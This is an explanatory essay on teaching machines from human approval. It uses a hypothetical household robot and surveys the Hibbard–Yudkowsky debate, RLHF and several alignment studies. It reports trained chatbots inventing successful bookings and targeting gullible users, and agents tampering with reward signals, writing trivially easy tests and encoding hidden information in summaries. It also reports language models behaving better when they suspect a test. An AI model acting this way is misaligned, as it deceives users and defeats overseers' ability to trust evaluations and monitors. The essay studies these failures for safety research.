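### The dispute over smiling faces

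Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that value human happiness itself. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. He suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and would value the happiness they predicted.

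Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the design would be fatal. In a 2003 mailing-list exchange, he objected that a euphoric drug or vast numbers of microscopic mannequins would satisfy it, and that the system would seem to work until it gained the power to make the mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that connected happiness with family, food, friends and freedom, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

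Three years later, Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine can tell two things apart without sorting them as a person would. Suppose the positive training examples are human smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats and boats. The rules "a happy human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these examples. A machine using the broader rule can see that a molecular smiley differs from a human face and still count both as smiles. Ana's robot had the same difficulty with "other people's post" and "anything sealed".

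The robot could resolve that difficulty with a contrasting case, such as a jar of jam. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that Hibbard's machine would not get such a case in time. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it about them. Once it can make them, "your frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces".

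Hibbard had already changed his design in a 2004 paper, which he quotes in an email to Yudkowsky (Hibbard, 2006). The paper proposed two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be reinforced when people agreed with it. The other would learn how to behave, and its reward would be the happiness that the first process recognised. In a later email that June, Hibbard withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition. He argued that people broadly agree on what counts as a human, and that a capable machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

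This is a reasonable answer to the worry about classification, provided that people judge the new cases before the machine acts on them. It does much less to address the worry about influence. In the essay *Magical Categories*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard, for the sake of argument, a machine that identifies human smiles perfectly. Once powerful enough, it could still force people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. He expected the 2004 design to lead to a machine that mass-produces things resembling people who say they agree.

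Hibbard's best reply is the one about his wife's voice. He valued her happiness, and her voice was evidence of it, so a recording would have been worthless to him. A machine could likewise treat smiles as evidence of happiness. But in the 2001 design, engineers build in the recognised expressions as the machine's values, and Hibbard did not explain how the machine would come to value what those expressions stand for.

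The two sides still disagreed in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, agreed but saw no reason why it would want to act on them. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution and accepted that a reward sent to a machine from its environment causes problems. His later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a utility function that depends on three separate histories, to deal with a machine that corrupts the source of its rewards.

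### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Neither side had a system to test. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a modest version of the problem with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users played by other language models. In each round the model held many conversations, and the training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

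Williams and colleagues simulated users who discussed personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about doing something risky for the first time, or asked political questions. They designed these users so that a harmful or dishonest reply could earn a better rating than a good one. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training.

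The booking conversations closely resemble the vase example. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned an error. The model learned to hide the failure by claiming that the booking had gone through, or to change what the user wanted by casting doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

In another experiment, Williams and colleagues used the conversations about personal problems but had only some users reward harmful replies. These susceptible users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

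A calculation with invented numbers shows why so few users are enough. Suppose ordinary users score an appropriate reply +1 and a harmful one −1, while susceptible users score an appropriate reply 0 and a harmful one +1.

| Behaviour | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to everyone | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | −0.96 |
| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | 1.00 |

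Targeting raises average approval only slightly, but it doesn't lower approval from the other 98%, so a training process that keeps improving the average will eventually produce it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

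The other remedy used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the false claims, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

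Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The reasoning the model wrote before replying was not a reliable warning either, because it usually justified a harmful reply as being for the user's good.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up for advice about risky acts unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can produce when some people reward bad behaviour, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings led a model to mislead the raters about its answers to factual and coding questions.

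The results are more worrying for a robot with one teacher. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. Ana's robot knows when she watches films and what cheers her up, so it could exploit weaknesses particular to her. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse if developers train a separate model for each user.

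One later proposal is to delay the rating until the user has seen more. According to *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Liang and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulation of the consequences of an AI system's answer before asking them to rate it. A user who can see that there is no ticket at the airport is unlikely to approve of the message that said there was one. In the vase example, Ana would always find the pieces, and the learner would lose 3 points every time it hid them. But Farquhar and colleagues think judging by outcomes creates a different problem, which their experiments illustrate.

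### Acting on what Ana would approve of

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. He explains in *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays, that he was responding to a debate that mostly assumed machines would pursue goals. *Abstract approval-direction*, another of his Arbital essays, defines such an agent as one that picks the act *a* with the highest V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection".

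A robot with the goal of satisfying Ana considers any action that would leave her satisfied, including hiding the pieces of a broken vase. An approval-directed robot rates each action by whether Ana would approve of it on reflection. She would not approve of the robot hiding the pieces, so V is low for that action however well the evening goes. The same test rules out waiting for a film to start, or persuading her to change her mind about the neighbour's post, if she would object to either plan on hearing it.

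The proposal also makes judging easier for the person in charge. Judging an act requires only a good sense of the next step, whereas judging a whole outcome could require foreseeing everything that follows from it. Ana still has to know enough to judge the act, and if the robot understands something about it that she doesn't, her approval may be based on incomplete information.

The hardest part is that V is hypothetical. Christiano notes that a formal definition would have to formalize "the operator" and "upon reflection". A real robot would have to estimate V from Ana's actual reactions, which it can influence.

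### Asking about one act while doing another

Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval* collects reactions that the robot's current act can't bias in its own favour. An obvious way to do this is for the robot to describe what it wants to do and wait for Ana's score before acting. If it proposes to put her in a good mood, she judges that proposal in her ordinary mood. But she would soon find it unbearable to be asked before every act.

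Decoupled approval achieves something similar without making the robot wait. At each step, the robot draws two acts independently from its current policy. It performs one, asks Ana about the other, and learns only from her answer.

Suppose the robot can hand Ana her bill or play her favourite song, and it currently does each half the time. She rates handing over the bill at +1. She rates the song at −0.5 because she is waiting for the bill, but hearing the song adds 2 points to her next rating.

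| Act | Ana's real opinion | Average rating if she rates the act just performed | Average rating if she rates an independently drawn act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the bill | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Play the song | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

With ordinary feedback, playing the song gets the higher rating. With decoupled feedback, the song is playing half the time whichever act Ana is rating, so each act's rating rises by 1 point on average. The difference between the ratings is still 1.5, as in her real opinion, so the robot learns to hand over the bill.

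Uesato and colleagues prove this more generally for feedback of the form

observed approval = real approval + *c*,

where *c* depends on the situation that the robot has brought about, but not on the act it asks about. In the version that adjusts the policy directly, the expected update is then the same as it would be without the distortion.

Their experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. For the approval-based learners, a network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human judge. This network was not designed to punish tampering.

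| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the act performed, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the act performed, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
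| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each act, while a policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of acts directly, as COACH does. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental.

Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring later rewards. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The detector had the same weakness as the filters in the chatbot experiments. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it.

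The guarantee holds only if the distortion is the same for every act the robot might ask about. A favourite song may raise all of Ana's ratings about equally, but a month of hearing that everyone reads the neighbours' post raises her rating of opened letters and not her rating of broken vases. Decoupled approval therefore protects against a general lift in mood much better than against a change in a particular standard. Ana also has to judge acts that haven't happened, and to know enough about what they would lead to. She can rate "hide the broken vase" fairly only if the robot describes the act that way.

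### Looking only one step ahead

A learner that ignores later rewards has less reason to set up a deception, but it may also fail at anything that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this in a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Instead of the total reward over time, a MONA agent maximises only

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the act.

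The overseer's approval takes into account how useful she thinks the act will be later, so the agent can learn long plans that make sense to her. It doesn't learn a plan merely because the plan led to more reward. The robot that opened letters to collect praise for resealing them would no longer have a reason to open them. TAMER also relies on its trainer to anticipate an act's later effects.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

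- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of good ones.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA it didn't, and it scored about as well as anyone could without that information.
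- An agent in a grid world could push a box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The loan experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce coded messages, but weaker evidence that monitoring caused them. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model conveyed it through tone instead. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding such mentions, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

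MONA can prevent some ways of hiding the broken vase but not others. Suppose the robot could persuade Ana to take a walk in the garden and then hide the pieces. Ordinary training would reward the persuasion partly for helping to avoid her frown. MONA would reward it only according to her opinion of the suggestion, so the robot would have no reason to lure her outside. But if she is already in the garden, the robot can hide the pieces in a single step. If its reward is her visible reaction, it still gets 0 for hiding them and −1 for owning up. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does nothing about such single-step cases, among which they include sycophancy.

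The overseer must also judge the act without using its real results. Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a second, unchanging model make each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The coded signals came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the second model. They object to ratings given in hindsight because the learner can gain by shaping the later events that decide the rating. But a rating given at once rewards whatever looks good then, which is how the chatbot learned to invent bookings. They consider ratings based on foresight safer for very capable systems, if other methods deal with the single-step cases.

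MONA also limits performance, because it can't teach an agent an excellent plan that makes no sense to the overseer, such as the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

### When Ana's standards change

Each of these remedies depends on Ana's opinion, which can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, by replacing its single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ, where θ represents the standards a person holds at a given time. The robot's actions can change θ, so an action that is bad by Ana's standards in January can be good by her standards in June.

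Suppose that in January she rates opening one of the neighbour's letters at −10. The robot could spend a month persuading her that opening them is harmless. She would rate the persuasion at −1 because it is tiresome, but afterwards she would rate each opened letter at +2, and the robot would have ten letters to open.

| Plan | Total by her January standards | Total by the standards she holds at the time |
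|---|---|---|
| Leave the letters alone | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade her, then open ten letters | −101 | +19 |

If each act is judged by the standards Ana holds when it happens, the robot has a reason to change those standards. This rule may seem the most natural, since it always respects her current wishes.

Keeping to the January standards removes that reason, but it also ignores changes for the better. Suppose Ana has always read her children's diaries, and in March she realises that this is wrong. A robot following her January standards would keep fetching the diaries for her.

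The designers could instead forbid the robot to influence her standards at all, but almost anything it says might influence them. Under that rule, it could hardly tell her that the neighbour was upset about his letter, or answer when she asks whether reading other people's post is illegal.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned system should aim for when standards can change. Each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in these settings.

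Ana could decide which kinds of influence she accepts. She might welcome facts about the neighbour and refuse a month of persuasion. That would rule out the plan with the ten letters, but the robot would have to ask her in January, because by June she may think the persuasion did her good.

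## Adopting the norm or seeking the approval

Imagine Ana has two robots, and neither opens the neighbour's letters while she is in the kitchen. The first has adopted the norm, so it leaves his letters alone whether or not anyone will react. The second wants Ana's approval and has learned that she disapproves of opening them. Ana can't tell the robots apart by watching them, but they behave differently when she is absent, mistaken or easily pleased.

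| Situation | Robot that holds the norm | Robot that wants approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is away and won't find out | Leaves the letters alone | Opens them if that helps it find the bill |
| Ana wrongly thinks the neighbour has let her read his post, and asks for a letter | Tells her that he hasn't | Opens it and gets her thanks |
| Ana praises any tidy pile of post without checking it | Leaves the letters alone | Opens them and tidies the pile |

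Many learners would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a robot gains *b* by opening a letter, counts the wrongness of the act as a cost *w*, and loses *d* if Ana disapproves, which happens with probability *p*. It opens the letter if

b > w + p × d.

Let *b* be 2. A robot with *w* = 3 and *d* = 0 never opens the letter. One with *w* = 0 and *d* = 5 leaves it alone while Ana watches, but opens it once the chance of her disapproval falls below 0.4. A mixed robot with *w* = 1 and *d* = 5 opens it only once that chance falls below 0.2. If Ana leaves the room for five minutes and returns to find the letter unopened, the robot may hold the norm, or it may have expected her to notice if it opened the letter.

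A robot can also hold the wrong norm. If the first robot has learned "never open anything sealed", it will refuse to open the jam even when Ana would be delighted, unless it still treats her reactions as evidence about the norm. The second robot opens the jam as soon as she smiles. A learner that seeks approval is easier to correct, but only while someone is there to show approval or disapproval.

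### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

*The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) quotes a version of this distinction by Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher. Smith thought people naturally want to please others and dislike offending them. He argued that this alone would only make them wish to appear fit for society. To make them anxious to be really fit for it, nature also gave them "a desire of being what ought to be approved of".

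Suppose the robot opens a letter and reseals it so well that Ana praises it for leaving the post alone. The robot has got what it wanted if it wants praise, but not if it wants to deserve praise, because it didn't do what she is praising it for.

Smith's second desire still refers to approval. So a learner that had it would need a way to work out what *ought* to be approved of, and Ana's opinion isn't always a reliable guide to that.

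Theriault and colleagues, who work in psychology and neuroscience, think Smith's two motives leave out a distinction. They separate three reasons for doing what other people expect:

- *Reputation-seeking* is acting to win praise or avoid blame.
- A *sense of should* is a felt obligation to meet other people's expectations, without aiming at any reward.
- *Moral obligation* comes from a personal value, and can require a person to defy expectations, for example by telling a painful truth.

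The sense of should covers much everyday conduct, such as suppressing a cough in a quiet hallway or passing the salt when someone asks. Theriault and colleagues doubt that concern for reputation explains all such conduct, partly because people who break with convention are often popular.

Theriault and colleagues base their own explanation on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total in humans. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and they argue that wrong predictions use up energy. When a person does something unexpected, they find it harder to predict how others will respond. Meeting others' expectations keeps the social world predictable, so living in it takes less energy. Theriault and colleagues suggest that people learn this from experience and feel it as anxiety about violating an expectation.

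This is a theory with a mathematical model, and much of its support comes from general findings about the brain. If it is right, a person can follow a norm without adopting it or caring about their reputation. But a "sense of should" can also support bad conduct. If Ana expected her robot to open the neighbour's letters, a robot with this motive would be inclined to open them.

The motive also might not survive in private. If the downside of breaking an expectation comes from other people's unpredictable responses, a violation that Ana never discovers should have no downside. The anxiety might still persist as a habit learned when people did notice.

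### What toddlers do when their mothers leave

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues have studied what young children do when nobody is supervising them. Kochanska's *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* reports on children whom researchers observed with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In the "do" sessions, the mother asked her child to tidy up toys, a tedious task. In the "don't" sessions, she told the child not to touch attractive objects within easy reach.

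The researchers distinguished two kinds of obedience that a count of obedient acts would not separate. A child showing *committed compliance* takes up the mother's request willingly and carries on without reminders, whereas one showing *situational compliance* cooperates only while the mother keeps prompting.

The researchers also observed the children alone in similar situations to see what they had internalized. Children who showed more committed compliance behaved better when alone, both at the same age and later, but situational compliance was not linked to how they behaved alone. Every age group found "do" harder than "don't", which fits the earlier suggestion that prohibitions are the easier part of morality to learn.

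The group found much the same in other studies. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, Kochanska and Aksan report that toddlers' committed compliance predicted how far they had internalised rules by preschool age, while their situational compliance did not. Some of the measures came from mothers' reports, so a mother's general opinion of her child could account for part of the link.

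These are correlations, and temperament could plausibly explain them. More fearful children and children with better self-control also showed more committed compliance, mostly in the "don't" sessions. Self-control could produce both willing obedience and restraint when a child is alone. A fearful child might also avoid the toys for fear that someone would come back, which would make that child more like Ana's second robot than her first.

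A good relationship seems to matter as well. Kochanska and Aksan, in *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance*, found that children who shared more happy moments with their mothers showed more committed compliance and had internalised more of the rules. Perhaps a child first follows a rule to please someone they love, and comes to hold the rule later. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, which used data on 1,364 children, describes children as progressing from situational compliance to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. If so, a two-year-old who needs constant reminders may be at an earlier stage.

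Kochanska tested one way obedience could turn into conscience. A child who often complies willingly might come to see itself as good, and this "moral self" might then guide its behavior. She interviewed 74 of the children at 56 months about how they saw themselves. The data supported the idea only for boys and only for prohibitions, and with a sample this small, they are weak evidence at best.

Ana couldn't rely on the same signs in a robot. Two-year-olds are poor at faking enthusiasm, so a toddler who seems eager probably is. But if Ana smiles more at a robot that puts the post away cheerfully and without reminders, training on her smiles will produce a cheerful robot that needs no reminders, regardless of how it behaves when she is out.

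### Byrnes's hypothesis of Approval Reward

Kochanska's studies leave open how a wish to please could turn into good conduct in private. To explain this, Steven Byrnes hypothesizes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that people have an inborn reward signal for other people's approval, which he calls "Approval Reward". Byrnes is an AI alignment researcher who studies how the brain's motivations work, in case engineers one day build AI that learns in a similar way. He thinks small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce the signal, but nobody has identified them.

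In his account, the signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good when the other person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. People care most about the approval of those they like and consider important, which is why a 13-year-old may copy the habits of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

The signal could come to affect conduct in private as follows:

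1. A friend is delighted when Ana hands in a lost purse, and the friend's delight is rewarding to Ana.
2. Her brain comes to associate this kind of act with the friend's delight.
3. She later finds another purse in an empty street. Imagining how her friend would see her produces a fainter version of the same reward.
4. She feels this as pride and hands in the purse, though nobody would have known if she had kept it.

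Byrnes guesses that people glance at themselves through other people's eyes thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this is also how people manage long-term plans. In his view, pride in the plan usually makes saving for a car rewarding straight away, even though it means giving up pleasure now and the car is three months off.

In the earlier formula, imagined disapproval adds to *w*, the penalty that remains when *p* is zero. If this is right, a person moved by Smith's desire for praise could act like someone moved by his desire to deserve it. They would still be responding to approval, but from someone they imagine.

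### Why a reward button might not have the same effect

Byrnes thinks Ana would get a different result if she pressed a hidden reward button whenever she noticed the robot following a rule, because this would teach the robot to want to be *noticed* following rules and would encourage deception. If the robot could see the button, it might come to want the button pressed and eventually try to take control of it.

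The difference is what triggers the reward. Ana presses her button only in response to what she observes, so the robot gets no reward for imagining a press. The human signal, as Byrnes describes it, also responds to the person's thoughts. For example, a person can feel ashamed just from considering reading someone else's letter.

Byrnes believes that many disagreements about the danger of advanced AI depend on whether it will have something like this signal. He considers three kinds of system:

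- Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Researchers disagree about whether this will last as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence.
- Systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning would have no such signal unless programmers wrote one into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
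- Idealised agents that only maximise a fixed utility function may have no place for it at all.

He also thinks human institutions depend on the signal. He roughly estimates that 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, so the honest majority of police officers and judges can usually deal with the corrupt few. He expects that figure to be zero by default for future human-level AIs. Rules that work among people could then fail among AIs that look for every chance to break them without being punished.

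### Doubts about building it into a machine

Byrnes strongly doubts that Approval Reward would make an advanced AI safe. By 2026 he was arguing both sides of one worry, that people may behave well in private only because they never quite rule out being caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A machine far more capable than the people around it might know that nobody would ever find out, and then imagining discovery would no longer deter it.

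Against this, he points out that people can care how a cartoon character would judge them, even though nobody expects the character to find out or tries to manipulate it into approving. He also doesn't much mind annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he is right, which suggests that he takes pride in being honest and correct and isn't simply afraid of disapproval. He tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind could persist despite a large difference in power, but only if designers set them up in the right way.

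The imagined reaction might also fade without real ones. Suppose the robot's imagined disapproval starts at 3 and falls by 10% for each month without a real reaction from anyone. After four months it is 1.97. If opening a letter is worth 2 and the robot is sure that nobody will find out, it now starts opening them. Designers could prevent the fading by fixing the value at 3, but then Ana couldn't correct the robot if it had learned to be ashamed of the wrong thing.

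Another difficulty is that honesty and the appearance of honesty usually earn the same approval. Byrnes expects the appearance to be easier to learn, because it is what affects the other person's immediate reaction. He therefore prefers to start with a machine built to dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. Such a machine might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. He calls this idea promising but far from a workable plan.

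One commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whose approval an AI would care about. People can observe birds' preferences, but they don't change their lunch because a bird disapproves of it. An AI might regard people the same way, or care more about the approval of other AIs. Byrnes replied that the answer would depend on design details that nobody has worked out.

Another reader was concerned that a capable system would game the approval signal. People can't easily edit their own minds or fool everyone around them for long, but an AI might be able to do both. Changing whose approval it imagines could be enough. One commenter described replacing the person they imagined with a fictional character of their own choosing, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for the first time. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a learner could keep seeking approval and lose the norms that came with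 it.

A third commenter thought the concept might be too flexible. If approval can explain why someone saves for a car, it may be able to explain almost anything, and it isn't clear what would count against it. Another reader suggested that saving feels good because the saver is progressing towards a goal, whether or not anyone approves. Byrnes replied to this reader that approval is only one of dozens of inborn drives, and that others can lead to plans too, even embarrassing ones, such as driving out to buy food when hungry. The reply limits what approval can explain, but it doesn't give a way to measure how much of a particular choice approval explains.

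One reader suggested that the signal may also be unnecessary, since any intelligent agent in an uncertain world would learn that acting in ways others approve of usually benefits it. Byrnes replied that an intelligent agent would also learn when it doesn't. He used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he understands why boots help, he sometimes leaves them at home. Similarly, a robot that left the neighbour's letters unopened only because this usually served its goals would open one when it could do so safely.

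### Models that suspect a test

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators looked for a similar difference in language models by comparing how the models behaved when they appeared to treat the situation as a test and when they didn't. Some models could often tell an artificial test from ordinary use. In several experiments, models misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. When researchers altered some models' internal activity to make them less likely to treat a situation as a test, certain kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The size of the effect varied between models and tests.

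These results are evidence that some of the good behaviour seen in tests wouldn't occur outside them, but they are weaker evidence about why. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its behaviour, and altering its internal activity can change more than the researchers intended. A model that held a norm might still break it in an obvious test, because opening an invented neighbour's letter harms nobody. That wouldn't explain the worrying results, in which models behaved better in tests.

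A model that behaves equally well in both conditions may still not hold the norm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer thinks a robot is equally likely to hold the norm or to want approval. The designer places a letter where the robot seems to be unwatched. A robot that holds the norm leaves the letter alone 95% of the time. One that wants approval leaves it alone 30% of the time if it believes it is unwatched, and 95% of the time if it suspects a test.

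| What the robot does | Probability that it holds the norm, if it never suspects a test | The same, if an approval-seeker would suspect a test 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the letter alone | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Opens the letter | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The more often a robot suspects it is being tested, the weaker the evidence its good behaviour gives that it has adopted the norm. Repeating the test can make this worse, because a robot that has found several letters left in empty rooms has reason to suspect that the next one is a test.

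Even a perfectly disguised test wouldn't distinguish a model that holds a norm from one that responds to imagined approval, since both would behave well when they thought no one was watching. Testers would need a case where the imagined judge would approve of the wrong act. If everyone whose reactions had shaped the robot thought it fine to read a lodger's post, a robot guided by their imagined approval would read it. The testers could count that as a failure only if they knew from some other source that reading the post was wrong.

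## Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with one teacher's reactions

Ana's robot learns from her judgements alone and can't check them against anyone else's. Companies that build chatbots usually collect judgements from many people, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Using many judges removes some of the errors that come from relying on a single teacher, but others remain and a few new ones are introduced.

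### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to open a neighbour's letter that may contain the user's own bill. Answer A says no and suggests knocking on the neighbour's door. Answer B says yes, because the neighbour surely won't mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide RLHF into three stages:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, a separate program that gives any answer a score *r*.
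3. Developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The second stage usually assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and a 1-point lead raises an answer's probability to 0.73. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so if 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point above B. It can then score answers that nobody has compared.

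In theory, the third stage ideally makes the new probability of each answer proportional to its old probability times exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.1, a lead of 1 makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. The model then almost always gives the answer that 73% of raters preferred.

Each step has a counterpart in Ana's kitchen:

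| RLHF | Learning from Ana |
|---|---|
| A rater picks the better of two finished answers | Ana frowns or smiles at an act as it happens |
| The record shows which answers the rater compared | The robot has to work out which act the frown was about |
| A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer | The robot predicts how Ana would judge an act, as TAMER does |
| Training makes high-scoring answers more likely | The robot chooses the act with the best prediction, or adjusts its policy |

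Asking raters to choose between answers avoids having to read a face and match a reaction to an act. But the choice doesn't show whether the rater preferred an answer for its honesty, politeness or length. The reward model has to infer the reason, just as the robot had to infer whether Ana's frown was about sealed things or other people's things.

The reward model can also score millions of answers without anyone looking at them, so the language model has many chances to find answers that score well but aren't good. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a larger reward model stood in for people's real opinions. The score the system was trained to raise kept rising after the larger model's score began to fall.

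### What a comparison repairs

Comparing two answers removes the effect of any mood that shifts both ratings equally. Suppose Ana would normally rate answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 0.5, so she prefers A with probability 0.62. On a bad evening she rates everything 2 points lower, which puts the answers at −1.0 and −1.5, but the gap and the probability stay the same. A robot that learned from her separate ratings that evening would have recorded both answers as bad.

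A mood that changes which answers she likes doesn't cancel out when she compares two answers. If she is worried about money and wants to be told yes, her mood might add 1 point to answer B alone. B then leads by 0.5, and the probability that she prefers A falls to 0.38. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an effect of this kind, in which stressed raters favour a particular style of answer.

The cancellation also has a drawback, because it leaves the scores without a natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would change none of the reward model's predictions, so no particular score marks where acceptable answers begin. If one answer explains how to steam the letter open and the other how to slit it neatly, raters can say which they prefer, but their choice can't show that both are wrong. For the reward model to learn the norm, the developers would have to include an answer that leaves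 the letter alone, or ask raters separately whether each answer is acceptable.

### What more raters repair

Pooling ratings reduces errors that differ between raters, but not errors they share. Suppose each rating of an answer is its true value, plus a bias of 0.5 that all raters share because they enjoy being told yes, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the ratings of 100 raters reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√100, or 0.1, but the average still overstates the true value by about 0.5.

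Asking Ana 100 times on different days would also reduce random noise, but it would not remove the effect of her settled tastes. The main advantage of many teachers over one teacher asked repeatedly is that pooling can average out personal tastes as well, if they vary independently. If raters' tastes have a standard deviation of 0.5, they typically shift the average of 100 raters by only about 0.05.

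The advantage shrinks when raters resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for people in groups of size *n* whose answers have a correlation of ρ within the group:

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

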